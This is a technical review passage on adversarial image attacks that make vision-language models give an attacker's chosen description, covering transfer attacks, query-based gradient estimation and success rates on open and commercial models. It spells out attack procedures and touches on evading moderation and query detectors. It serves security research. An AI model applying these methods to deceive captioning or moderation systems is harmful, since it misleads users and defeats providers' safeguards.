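Img2Prompt's result is harder to explain. Img2Prompt uses BLIP to caption the parts of a picture that are relevant to the question, and a language model then answers from those captions. BLIP's score rose by 0.305, so one would expect Img2Prompt to be vulnerable too. Perhaps selecting only parts of the picture removes the false content. Img2Prompt also tends to give very short answers, which may not resemble a full target caption even when they agree with it. We can't tell from the scores which explanation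 is right.

### Larger models

Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, concluded that models with more parameters are less susceptible. Their attack works with text as well as pictures. In every round, an open captioning model describes the altered picture as it currently stands, and the attack mixes the embeddings of the picture and the description:

$$F_{\text{adv}} = \alpha\, E_v(x_{\text{adv}}) + (1-\alpha)\, E_t(T_{\text{adv}})$$

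$E_v$ and $E_t$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the new description, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between image and text. The attack computes the same kind of mixture for the original and the target, then changes the pixels to move $F_{\text{adv}}$ towards the target's mixture and away from the original's. Xie and colleagues also had a language model shorten each target caption to what a picture can show. For example, "The little girl is taking tennis lesson to learn how to play" became "The little girl is taking tennis lesson".

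The surrogate was CLIP ViT-B/16, with ε = 8 and 100 rounds of PGD. A language model then judged the answers. It gave 1 point if the answer matched the target, 0.5 if the answer was unrelated to the original picture but didn't match the target either, and 0 if the attack failed. The published "target" rate is the average of these points, so it gives half credit to answers that are merely wrong. A second rate, "fool", counts both kinds of wrong answer in full. If $s$ is the share of targeted successes and $f$ the share of answers that were only wrong, then

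$$\text{target} = s + \tfrac{1}{2}f, \qquad \text{fool} = s + f, \qquad \text{so} \quad s = 2 \cdot \text{target} - \text{fool}.$$

The last column applies this formula to the published rates:

| Victim | Target rate | Fool rate | Targeted successes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
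| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

On LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of the published target rate comes from half points. The attack made the 7-billion-parameter model give an unrelated description in 28.4% of cases, but it produced the chosen description in fewer than one in a hundred. Ordinary captioning mistakes can't account for much of the 28.4%, because a weaker attack in the same test fooled this model in only 3.0% of cases. Xie and colleagues say that misleading large models into unrelated answers is much easier than getting targeted ones, and the calculated rates support this more strongly than the published ones do.

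The evidence on model size is much weaker. ViECap and SmallCap are small captioning models, and like UniDiffuser they use CLIP image encoders from the ViT-B series, the same series as the surrogate. LLaVA-1.5 uses ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution. It therefore differs from the other three in its encoder as well as its number of parameters, and the encoder may well matter more.

The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 allow a fairer comparison because they share an encoder design and differ mainly in the language model. Chain of Attack fooled the larger version slightly less often (24.3% against 28.4%), but MF-ii fooled it more often (6.9% against 4.7%). Two other attacks have identical CLIP scores on both versions under every text encoder, which again suggests a copying error. These results are not a sound basis for a general conclusion about model size.

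### Newer open models

Later results suggest the opposite. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) attacked five open models using 100 random pairs of source and target pictures, with ε = 16. They judged success by Li and colleagues' caption comparison, with the same threshold of 0.3. AttackVLM is Zhao and colleagues' attack, used here without queries. M-Attack, from Li and colleagues, and FOA-Attack are later methods that match smaller parts of the picture as well as the whole, using several surrogate models at once.

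| Attack and surrogate | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/16 | 5% | 10% | 11% | 32% | 33% |
| AttackVLM, ViT-B/32 | 9% | 14% | 15% | 12% | 12% |
| AttackVLM, LAION | 15% | 27% | 28% | 47% | 48% |
| M-Attack, several | 39% | 53% | 54% | 69% | 59% |
| FOA-Attack, several | 42% | 57% | 57% | 72% | 61% |
| VISTA-Proxy, several | 53% | 72% | 73% | 81% | 68% |

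The number before the B in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Every attack in the table fooled Qwen2.5-VL-7B more often than the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model, by 14 percentage points for M-Attack and 15 for FOA-Attack. These gaps are imprecise, because with 100 pairs a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. All the attacks also used the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be. Still, the results do not suggest that the larger model is safer.

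Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that describes pictures in more detail gives the judge more to match, so it could have a higher attack rate even if its encoder is no easier to fool. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test this on the open models. Across model families, vulnerability doesn't follow size either. GLM-4.1V, the largest victim, was easier to fool than InternVL3 under M-Attack, and LLaVA-1.5, an older model about the same size as the middle two, was the easiest to fool.

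In all nine attack settings that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report, the rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B differ by at most one point. Using the same 100 pairs would bring the rates closer together, but agreement this close is surprising for models with different developers and encoders. The results need an independent repeat before anyone relies on small differences between victim models.

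VISTA-Proxy is Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own attack. It covers parts of the original picture with grey squares of 32 × 32 pixels and prompts an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what remains. Two further prompts test how readily Qwen3-VL accepts the target's content. The attack uses the changes in Qwen3-VL's answers to map the regions that matter most. It then allows alterations up to the full ε in those regions and smaller ones elsewhere. With 40 covered versions, this takes 121 queries to Qwen3-VL per picture and none to the victim. Its success rate averaged 69.4% across the five victims, compared with 57.8% for FOA-Attack.

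Some of these results don't test transfer to unfamiliar encoders. VISTA's eight surrogates include CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses, so the 81% on LLaVA is close to a full-access attack on the encoder. Another surrogate comes from the InternVL family. Qwen3-VL is related to the two Qwen victims, but that doesn't seem to have helped much, since VISTA's gain over FOA-Attack was 16 points on InternVL3 and 15 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

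### Why an alteration carries over

Transfer is easy to explain between models that share an encoder, but harder to explain between independently trained encoders.

The three AttackVLM rows are evidence against shared training data as the deciding factor in transfer. Shared data is a possible explanation because two networks trained on the same pictures might learn the same accidental associations, which an attack could exploit in both. But OpenAI trained ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and LLaVA's encoder on the same data, and their transfer rates differed. A picture prepared on ViT-B/16 fooled LLaVA-1.5 in 32% of cases, while one prepared on ViT-B/32 did so in only 12%. Pictures prepared on an encoder trained on LAION, a different public collection, had the highest success rate, at 47%.

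That comparison doesn't rule out training data as the explanation. LAION also consists of images and text from the web, so it resembles OpenAI's dataset, and the LAION encoders among VISTA's surrogates are larger than the two ViT-B versions. They also use 14-pixel patches, as LLaVA's encoder does. ViT-B/16's patches are nearly that small, while ViT-B/32's are more than twice as wide. Patch size could therefore explain the order just as well, although on the Qwen models and InternVL3 the images from ViT-B/32 did slightly better than those from ViT-B/16.

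The other possible explanation for transfer is that separately trained networks learn many of the same features because those features are useful. In an early version of this argument, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that if classifiers trained for the same task all come to resemble the same linear function, a perturbation direction that fools one should fool the rest.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found more direct evidence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They slightly altered training pictures so that a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then labelled each picture with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the class and help to identify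 it. Another network is likely to learn the same patterns, so an attack that uses them should transfer.

Those experiments used classifiers, so they show that the mechanism exists but not that it accounts for transfer between VLMs. Results on GLM-4.1V hint that it does. The model's encoder started as Apple's AIMv2, which learned by predicting pieces of pictures and text in sequence, whereas CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions. Pictures prepared on the LAION encoder still fooled GLM-4.1V in 48% of cases, which neither a shared encoder nor a shared training objective can explain.

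Common features would also explain why it helps to use several surrogates. An alteration prepared on one encoder relies partly on patterns that other encoders share and partly on quirks of that encoder. If the alteration has to work on several encoders at once, the quirks of any single one help the attack less. But using several surrogates isn't enough by itself. Two older attacks that did so, SSA-CWA and AdvDiffVLM, averaged 1.2% and 2.4% on the five open victims, far below AttackVLM's 33.0% with the single LAION encoder. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't list the surrogates for each of the older attacks, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the encoders from that of the method.

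### When transfer fails

A failed transfer doesn't prove that the victim is robust, because the attack may be weak or the surrogate badly chosen. For example, LLaVA's average score hardly changed under attack in 2023, and in 2024 Chain of Attack got the chosen description from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 in under 1% of cases. M-Attack then got its target from the same model in 69% of cases.

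The tests differ in several ways, so a better attack doesn't explain the whole jump. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy allowed twice the budget and 300 rounds instead of 100. Their threshold of 0.3 may also accept answers that the judge in *Chain of Attack* would have marked as merely wrong.

The perturbation budget alone probably explains little. When Xie and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 32, the average CLIP score of their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose only from 0.487 to 0.493, so a larger budget barely helped with that surrogate and objective. The choice of surrogate made far more difference. With different surrogates, AttackVLM's results on the same model ranged from 12% to 47% at the same budget.

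Even within one study, how robust a set of models appears can depend mostly on which attack researchers use. *VCP-Attack* (2026) reports that its own attack had an average success rate of 94.20% on seven open models, compared with 71.89% for M-Attack and 70.94% for FOA-Attack. The last two ranked in the opposite order in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test.

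## Query tests: what the victim's own answers add

In the transfer tests of Zhao and colleagues, the answers of LLaVA and Img2Prompt hardly moved towards the attacker's target. An attacker who can show trial images to the victim has a further option, because each answer gives a hint about how to improve the image. Zhao and colleagues used these hints through a third objective, matching text-text features (MF-tt):

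$$\underset{\|x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{adv}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; g_\psi\big(p_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}; c_{\text{in}})\big)^\top g_\psi(c_{\text{tar}})$$

The victim $p_\theta$ generates an answer to the question $c_{\text{in}}$ about the altered picture. The attacker embeds this answer with a text encoder $g_\psi$ on their own computer and measures its similarity to the embedding of the target sentence. This similarity is a more direct measure of the attacker's goal than the MF-it or MF-ii objectives because it depends on the text the victim generates. But the attacker can't calculate its gradient, which would require backpropagating through the victim's weights.

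### Estimating a gradient from text

Zhao and colleagues estimated the gradient with the random gradient-free (RGF) method, which needs only trial images and scores:

1. Start from the picture that MF-ii produced on the surrogate, show it to the victim and score the answer against the target text.
2. Make 100 copies of the picture and add different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 8 colour levels.
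3. Show all the copies to the victim and score each answer.
4. Multiply each noise pattern by the change in score that it caused, and average the results.
5. Move every colour value one level up or down, according to the sign of its entry in that average, and clip the total alteration to ±8.
6. Repeat from the new picture, for eight rounds in all.

With $s(x)$ for the score of the victim's answer to picture $x$, $\delta_n$ for the noise patterns, $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise and $N$ for the number of copies, the estimate in step 4 is

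$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[s(x_{\text{adv}} + \sigma\delta_n) - s(x_{\text{adv}})\big]\,\delta_n.$$

Take a picture with only four colour values, whose current answer scores 0.50, and three made-up noise patterns:

| Noise pattern | Score of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, −1, −1) | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| (+1, −1, +1, −1) | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| (−1, +1, +1, −1) | 0.54 | +0.04 |

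Multiplying each pattern by its change and adding the results gives (−0.02, +0.12, −0.04, −0.06). Dividing by $N\sigma$ makes these numbers smaller but doesn't change their signs, so the attack raises the second value by one level and lowers the other three, a combination that none of the three trials used. The second entry is the largest because the score rose both times that value went up and fell the one time it went down, which makes the trial that lowered the score as useful as the other two.

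Eight rounds of 100 noisy copies take 800 queries per image, or 808 counting the noise-free copy each round needs for comparison. Zhao and colleagues give these settings but not the total, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also put at about 800. Many of the noisy copies exceed the budget of ε = 8 because the noise is added to an already altered image. The test allows this, since only the final image has to stay within ε.

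### Why the starting picture matters

One hundred noise patterns are very few for a picture with 150,528 colour values. To see how few, suppose that the score has a true gradient of length 1 and changes in exact proportion to it. On average, the part of the estimate that points along the true gradient has length 1. The rest is leftover noise spread over all the other directions, with a length of about $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ colour values. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

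$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + d/N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{100}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.03.$$

A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1, and a random guess has an average cosine of 0. If every colour value had equal influence, a step based on this estimate would move about 51% of them the right way, compared with 50% for a random step. This small advantage still matters because there are so many values. In the earlier linear example, a perfectly planned change of 8 levels raised the similarity by 0.47, while random noise typically shifted it by 0.001. Eight estimated steps of one level each would raise it by about 0.01.

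The query stage is also short, and it corrects the existing attack more than it searches for a new one. In eight steps of one level, it can bring a colour value that MF-ii left at +8 no further than 0, so it can undo parts of the transferred alteration but can't push them in the opposite direction.

The score also depends on text, which changes in jumps. If the victim writes "a dog on a lawn" for the starting picture and for all 100 noisy copies, every difference in the formula is zero, so the estimate is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the 100 queries about which direction to go. Even a change in wording may not help. Going from "a dog" to "a brown dog" changes the text embedding slightly but gives the attacker almost no information about how to get a birthday cake. An answer that already mentions a cake beside the dog is a much better place to start, because noise can plausibly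 change it to one about the cake alone.

This explains why Zhao and colleagues used noise as strong as the whole budget. The formula becomes exact only as the noise shrinks towards zero, but very weak noise would rarely change a word of the answer. In a separate example, they added noise to a finished adversarial picture. Without noise, the answer was "A red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch", as the attacker wanted. With a standard deviation of 0.025 (about 6 levels, as the colour scale must run from 0 to 1), the answer described the bird as sitting on a sunflower. With more noise, the answer again described the original painting of three sunflowers. Noise of 8 levels is therefore strong enough to change at least some answers, mostly to the attack's disadvantage, and the formula can use those changes for the worse.

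A victim that generates its words partly at random may describe the same picture differently from one query to the next, and the formula would count that difference as an effect of the noise pattern.

### Gains on the six open models

These are the average CLIP scores between answers and target texts, before and after the queries:

| Victim | Unaltered | MF-ii only | MF-ii, then MF-tt | Gain from queries |
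|---|---|---|---|---|
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.092 |
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |

Adding queries raised every victim's score, especially for the two models that had looked safe under transfer. For LLaVA, the queries added almost twelve times as much to the score as the transferred image had. A transfer test alone would have made these two models look much more robust than they were.

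The result for Img2Prompt doesn't seem to fit the argument about starting pictures. Its starting score was only 0.015 above that of unaltered photographs, yet it gained more than three times as much as BLIP. It also takes pictures of 384 × 384 pixels, which have 442,368 colour values, so the estimated gradient should have been even noisier (a cosine of about 0.015) than for the smaller pictures.

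One possible explanation is that the score understated how good the starting picture was. Img2Prompt answers from captions that BLIP writes, and MF-ii had already moved BLIP's captions a long way towards the target. Much of the false content may already have been in those captions but not in the final answer, so that a small correction was enough to make it appear there. The final score of 0.791 is not far below BLIP's 0.846, as one would expect if this were true. Zhao and colleagues don't report the intermediate captions, so this remains a guess.

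Zhao and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. They gave the transfer stage a limit $\varepsilon_t$ and the query stage a limit $\varepsilon_q$, with $\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_q = 8$, and compared different splits against transfer alone and queries alone. Combining the two worked best. This supports using queries to refine a transferred picture, but the only victim was UniDiffuser, on which transfer already worked well. The best split could be different for LLaVA, where transfer achieved almost nothing. Anyone repeating the work also needs to check which limit applies, because Zhao and colleagues published one script that keeps both stages within a shared budget and another that gives each stage its own. The second allows a larger total change, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the first.

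### Optimising the score that measures success

MF-tt raises the similarity between the answer and the target under a CLIP text encoder, and the table reports the same kind of similarity. The gains may therefore come from optimising for the metric itself. MF-it gives reason for caution, since it reached implausibly high scores on the encoder it optimised and then transferred poorly.

Zhao and colleagues don't name the text encoder that MF-tt optimised, so we can't leave it out of the average. But they report separate scores for five CLIP text encoders, and all five rose for all six victims. For Img2Prompt the gains were 0.301, 0.304, 0.304, 0.299 and 0.367. For LLaVA they ranged from 0.119 to 0.156. If the attack had mainly exploited the quirks of one encoder, that encoder's gain should be far larger than the others, and none is.

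MF-tt is also less able than MF-it to raise its score without matching the target's meaning. MF-it could choose any pixels within the budget, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. With MF-tt, the encoder scores only the victim's answers, which are mostly ordinary sentences. It's hard to see how a fluent sentence could score far higher under five encoders without its content getting closer to the target.

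Still, the five encoders all belong to the CLIP family, so they may share mistakes. For example, they could all overrate an answer that repeats the target's nouns but gets the relation between them wrong. The gains are good evidence that the answers became closer to the target, but they don't show how many matched it. LLaVA's score of 0.542 after 800 queries is lower than BLIP-2's score with transfer alone, and it is reported without a success rate.

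### Asking the victim where to look

The VISTA attack of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy queries a model about partly covered pictures and uses the answers only to help decide where to perturb. The surrogates alone determine whether each colour value goes up or down. The answers come from an open model in VISTA-Proxy, the version in the transfer tests, and from the victim itself in VISTA-Victim.

The model's answers about each covered square give four numbers between 0 and 1, and the attack ranks the squares by a weighted average of them. The first number measures how much the model's neutral description of the picture changes (40%). The next two measure how far the model accepts the target, once with a prompt that only raises it as a possibility (25%) and once with a prompt that suggests it outright (20%). The last measures how far the neutral description moves from the original content towards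 the target (15%).

Suppose covering a dog's face gives values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order, and covering a patch of grass gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. The face scores 0.325 and the grass scores 0.15, so the attack concentrates on the face.

VISTA uses 121 queries per picture, less than a sixth of what MF-tt uses, but its task is far easier. MF-tt must estimate a direction for each of 150,528 colour values, whereas VISTA needs only a rough ranking of regions. A 224 × 224 picture has 49 regions if each region is 32 × 32 pixels.

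Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both versions on three commercial models, again with 100 image pairs and ε = 16. Both AttackVLM rows use images prepared on one CLIP encoder (ViT-B/16).

| Attack | Queries to the victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, transfer only | 0 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| AttackVLM with MF-tt | about 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
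| VISTA-Victim, 20 squares | 61 | 90% | 79% | 59% |
| VISTA-Victim, 40 squares | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| VISTA-Victim, 120 squares | 361 | 96% | 87% | 71% |

For MF-tt, 800 queries made no measurable difference, as one would expect when the starting picture is so poor that the victim's answers carry no useful signal. This doesn't show that MF-tt is useless against commercial models, because VISTA prepared its pictures on eight surrogates, while MF-tt had to start from one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't run the fairer test of giving MF-tt a strong starting picture.

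The two versions of VISTA differ surprisingly little. Querying the victim instead of an open model added 4 points on GPT-5, 4 on Gemini and 6 on Claude. With 100 pairs per model, the 95% confidence intervals overlap on all three. For Claude, they run from 54.2% to 72.7% without victim queries and from 60.4% to 78.1% with them. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, and all three models showed a gain. But if we pool the models and treat the tests as independent, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

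When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy removed the map from VISTA-Victim, the success rate on Claude fell from 70% to 19%. It fell by only 6 points on GPT-5 and 2 on Gemini, though there was little left to gain on GPT-5, where M-Attack reached 96% without queries. The choice of model used to draw the map hardly matters. With the older Qwen2.5-VL in place of Qwen3-VL, VISTA-Proxy still reached 92%, 80% and 62%. Different models' descriptions seem to depend on much the same parts of a picture, so an attacker can use a free local model to learn most of what the victim's answers would reveal.

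The number of squares also seems to matter more than the choice of model. VISTA-Victim with 20 squares did slightly worse on every victim than VISTA-Proxy with 40. Twenty squares can cover at most 41% of the image and 40 can cover up to 82%, which would also explain why further squares helped so little.

All these rates depend on the larger budget. At ε = 8, the limit that Zhao and colleagues used, VISTA-Victim reached 82% on GPT-5, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude, where FOA-Attack also reached 5%. At ε = 4, VISTA-Victim's rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%. Knowing where to perturb apparently helps little when the permitted changes are too small to convey the target.

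Without victim queries, VISTA-Proxy also succeeded against commercial models that reason at length before answering, with success rates of 81% on OpenAI's o3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 57% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of its pictures by hand through the ordinary websites of the three main victims and report an overall success rate of 92%. That is well above the 79% average in the main test, but they don't say how they selected the pictures. The 92% is therefore better read as a check that the attack survives a normal upload.

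### Patches under text-only access

Gradient estimation is also easier when an attack concentrates on a few regions. HardPatch, the attack in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), starts without a surrogate picture and uses only the victim's text. It divides the picture into 49 patches, blacks them out one at a time and ranks them by how much the answer changes. It then replaces the most sensitive patch with random noise and improves that noise through trial queries. If the answer is still too far from the target, it adds the next patch, to a maximum of four.

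In a 224 × 224 picture, one patch has 3,072 colour values. HardPatch uses 200 noise patterns per step. By the earlier formula, that many patterns would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.25 to the true gradient, almost ten times as high as for the whole picture. But HardPatch averages only the patterns that raised the score and ignores how much they raised it, which lowers the cosine to about 0.14 under the same linear assumption.

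For the target "Unknown", the average similarity between answer and target was 0.80 to 0.88 on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP (another open model), compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for unaltered pictures. When Ai and colleagues blacked out the patches without optimising any noise, the similarity stayed below 0.48 on the three models they checked, so hiding the object isn't enough. Choosing patches in random order gave 0.67 to 0.74, which supports the ranking step.

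The objection about optimising the measured score applies more strongly to HardPatch than to MF-tt. HardPatch stops as soon as the similarity to the target passes 0.8, and Ai and colleagues then report that similarity. This stopping rule would produce averages slightly above 0.8 whenever the attack reaches its threshold, whatever the quality of the answers. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 the averages were 0.759 and 0.772, so some of those attempts must have ended below 0.8. Ai and colleagues define a targeted success as an exact match with the target text but don't report how often that happened.

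The targets are also easier to achieve than a false description, such as one of a birthday cake. Apart from "Bomb", they are phrases such as "I do not know" and "I cannot answer", which a model might well produce when parts of a picture are missing. The stated limit is ε = 16, but replacing a patch with random noise would normally change its colours by far more than 16 levels, so it is unclear how the limit applies.

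The reported query count for HardPatch also conflicts with its settings. Ai and colleagues say that it typically needs 100 to 300 queries, but they specify 200 noise patterns in each of 100 steps for every patch, which makes 20,000 queries for one patch and 80,000 for four. Even the ranking and a single step would together take about 250. Estimating a gradient for one small region is a sound idea, but the claim that it takes fewer queries than other methods should be checked with a new count.

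### What queries cost

Query fees are a minor obstacle. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid between 0.13 and 0.18 cents per call, or 15 to 21 cents for the 121 queries used on one picture. The table applies their prices to the other attacks and adds the time each would take under a hypothetical limit of ten calls per minute.

| Attack | Queries per image | Approximate price | Time at ten calls per minute |
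|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | $0.15–0.21 | 12 minutes |
| MF-tt | 808 | $1.03–1.42 | 81 minutes |
| HardPatch, full settings | up to 80,000 | $102–141 | 5.6 days |

A rate limit therefore hardly affects an attacker who wants one picture and can wait an hour, but it does hinder one who wants thousands of pictures or whose method needs tens of thousands of queries per picture.

Detection is a more serious problem, because the queries look alike. In each round of MF-tt, the victim receives 100 copies of one picture that differ only in faint noise. VISTA-Victim sends 40 copies that differ in one square, covering 2% of the picture, and sends each copy three times. A provider could store a short fingerprint of every recent upload, compare new uploads with these fingerprints, and block any account that sends too many near-identical pictures. This defence makes attacks harder but doesn't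 rule them out, because researchers have developed attacks that vary their queries to get past such detectors. Neither Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy nor Ai and colleagues report whether any provider flagged their queries.

The total number of queries can also be a poor measure of an attack. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) propose counting the queries that a security system flags as bad. They argue that these are far worse for the attacker than other queries because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account.

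For false descriptions, the difference depends on the original picture. An attacker who wants a dog described as a cake can send hundreds of dog pictures without breaking any rule, and only their similarity might attract attention. An attacker who wants a moderation system to describe a banned picture as harmless is in a much worse position, because every failed trial shows the system a banned picture. Most of VISTA-Victim's covered copies would probably fail in this way, since a single grey square rarely hides what a picture shows. VISTA-Proxy sends the victim only the finished picture. It scored 4 to 6 points lower in the tests on commercial models, but this is a small disadvantage for an attacker who needs to avoid failed trials.

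## Tests of commercial services

Providers of commercial models don't disclose the image encoder, its training data or how the service processes uploads, so most tests of these services are transfer tests. Dong, Chen and colleagues ran one in 2023 on Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* With their method, SSA-CWA, they used several surrogates to search for an alteration that keeps its effect when the picture changes slightly. To help find one, they varied the picture's frequency content (roughly, the balance between fine detail and broad shapes) during the search.

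Li and colleagues report a 22% success rate and a 5% rejection rate on Bard. Rejections are hard to score because a refusal gives the user no false description but doesn't show that the model recognised the picture correctly. Li and colleagues don't say what counted as a success, so the 22% isn't comparable with later targeted rates. In 2025, they used SSA-CWA for targeted attacks with ε = 16, and it succeeded in 9% of cases on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 and 4% on Gemini 2.0.

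In 21% of the failed attempts on GPT-4o and 75% of those on Gemini, the model gave a vague answer with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". In these cases, the alteration had evidently disrupted the model's processing of the image without conveying the target. Li and colleagues also found that the failed alterations had little recognisable structure, with values spread almost evenly over the permitted range.

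### Why random crops help

Li and colleagues designed M-Attack, published in March 2025, to add that structure. At every step, it crops a random piece covering at least half of the altered picture and enlarges it to full size. It then moves the piece's embedding towards that of a random piece of the target picture, averaging over three CLIP surrogates.

Suppose the target is a birthday cake. If the altered dog photograph resembles a cake only when the encoder processes the whole picture in exactly the same alignment, the alteration stops working as soon as the crop moves. To score well over hundreds of different crops, the alteration needs cake-like details that an encoder can recognise in many positions and at several sizes. An unknown encoder that resizes pictures differently is also more likely to respond to such details.

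The results fit this explanation. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on commercial models. Zhao and colleagues saw the same reversal with MF-it in 2023. Cropping the altered picture was essential, but cropping the target made little difference. Using one surrogate instead of three cut the success rate by about 40%.

The most important surrogate depended on the victim model. When Li and colleagues left out ViT-B/32, the attack's success rate fell from 26% to 3% on Claude 3.5, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. Leaving out the surrogate trained on LAION data reduced the rate on GPT-4o to 66%.

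FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, compares the two pictures in more detail than M-Attack. An image encoder of this type produces one embedding for the whole picture and one for each small patch. M-Attack aligns only the whole-picture embeddings, while FOA-Attack also aligns the patch embeddings.

### Averaging over many crops

The group behind M-Attack later found a flaw in its use of crops. The image encoders divide a picture along a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels puts different pixels into every patch. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues compared the gradients from pairs of overlapping crops. When the overlap was below 80%, the cosine between the two gradients was less than 0.1. Between consecutive steps of M-Attack it was close to zero,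 so the steps changed the picture in almost unrelated directions.

Their remedy, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of $K$ crops before each step. Write the gradient from crop $k$ as $g_k = \mu + \xi_k$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible crops and $\xi_k$ is the error peculiar to this one. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared length of that error, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the errors of two crops. The variance of the averaged gradient then has the bound

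$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The term $\sigma^2/K$ is the part of the error that differs from crop to crop, so averaging over ten crops reduces it to a tenth. The term with $\bar\rho$ is the error that the crops have in common. For example, if all ten crops are compared with the same unrepresentative view of the target, they all err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce that error. With an assumed $\bar\rho$ of 0.1, the bound is $0.19\sigma^2$ for ten crops and $0.109\sigma^2$ for a hundred, and it never falls below $0.1\sigma^2$. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few crops. In practice, ten crops were enough for a clear improvement, and a hundred added a little more.

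Zhao, Li and colleagues interpret the term with $\bar\rho$ as the useful direction that survives averaging. This seems to be a mistake. The useful direction is $\mu$, which the formula subtracts before measuring any correlation, so the term with $\bar\rho$ captures shared error that survives averaging. The bound still holds, but it only concerns noise in the surrogates' gradients. Experiments are needed to determine whether the cleaner direction also fools a commercial model.

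The experiments suggest that the averaging helps, though V2 also adds pictures similar to the target, reuses gradients from earlier steps and uses a different set of surrogates. In one test on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the complete method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 57% without the averaging and 49% without both the averaging and the extra target pictures. M-Attack reached 40%, so some of the gain probably comes from the choice of surrogates.

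V2 also did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500. But V2 evaluates ten crops per step, so it evaluated 1,000 crops to M-Attack's 500, and the result doesn't show that V2 needs less computation.

### Success by budget

These are the targeted success rates of the original M-Attack at three budgets, with 100 image pairs per victim model. Li and colleagues tested the first three models, and Zhao, Li and colleagues tested the other four.

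| Victim | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 23% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 47% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 75% | 95% |

Testing at only one perturbation budget (ε) can be misleading. At ε = 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra look about equally safe, but at ε = 16 the attack works more than twice as often on Gemini as on GPT-6 Astra. Most of the increase in the attack's success rate comes between ε = 4 and ε = 8 on GPT-4o, and between ε = 8 and ε = 16 on Claude 3.5.

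A better attack can also make up for a smaller budget. At ε = 8, V2 succeeded in 44% of cases on Astra, slightly more than M-Attack did at ε = 16. At ε = 4, it succeeded in only 13%.

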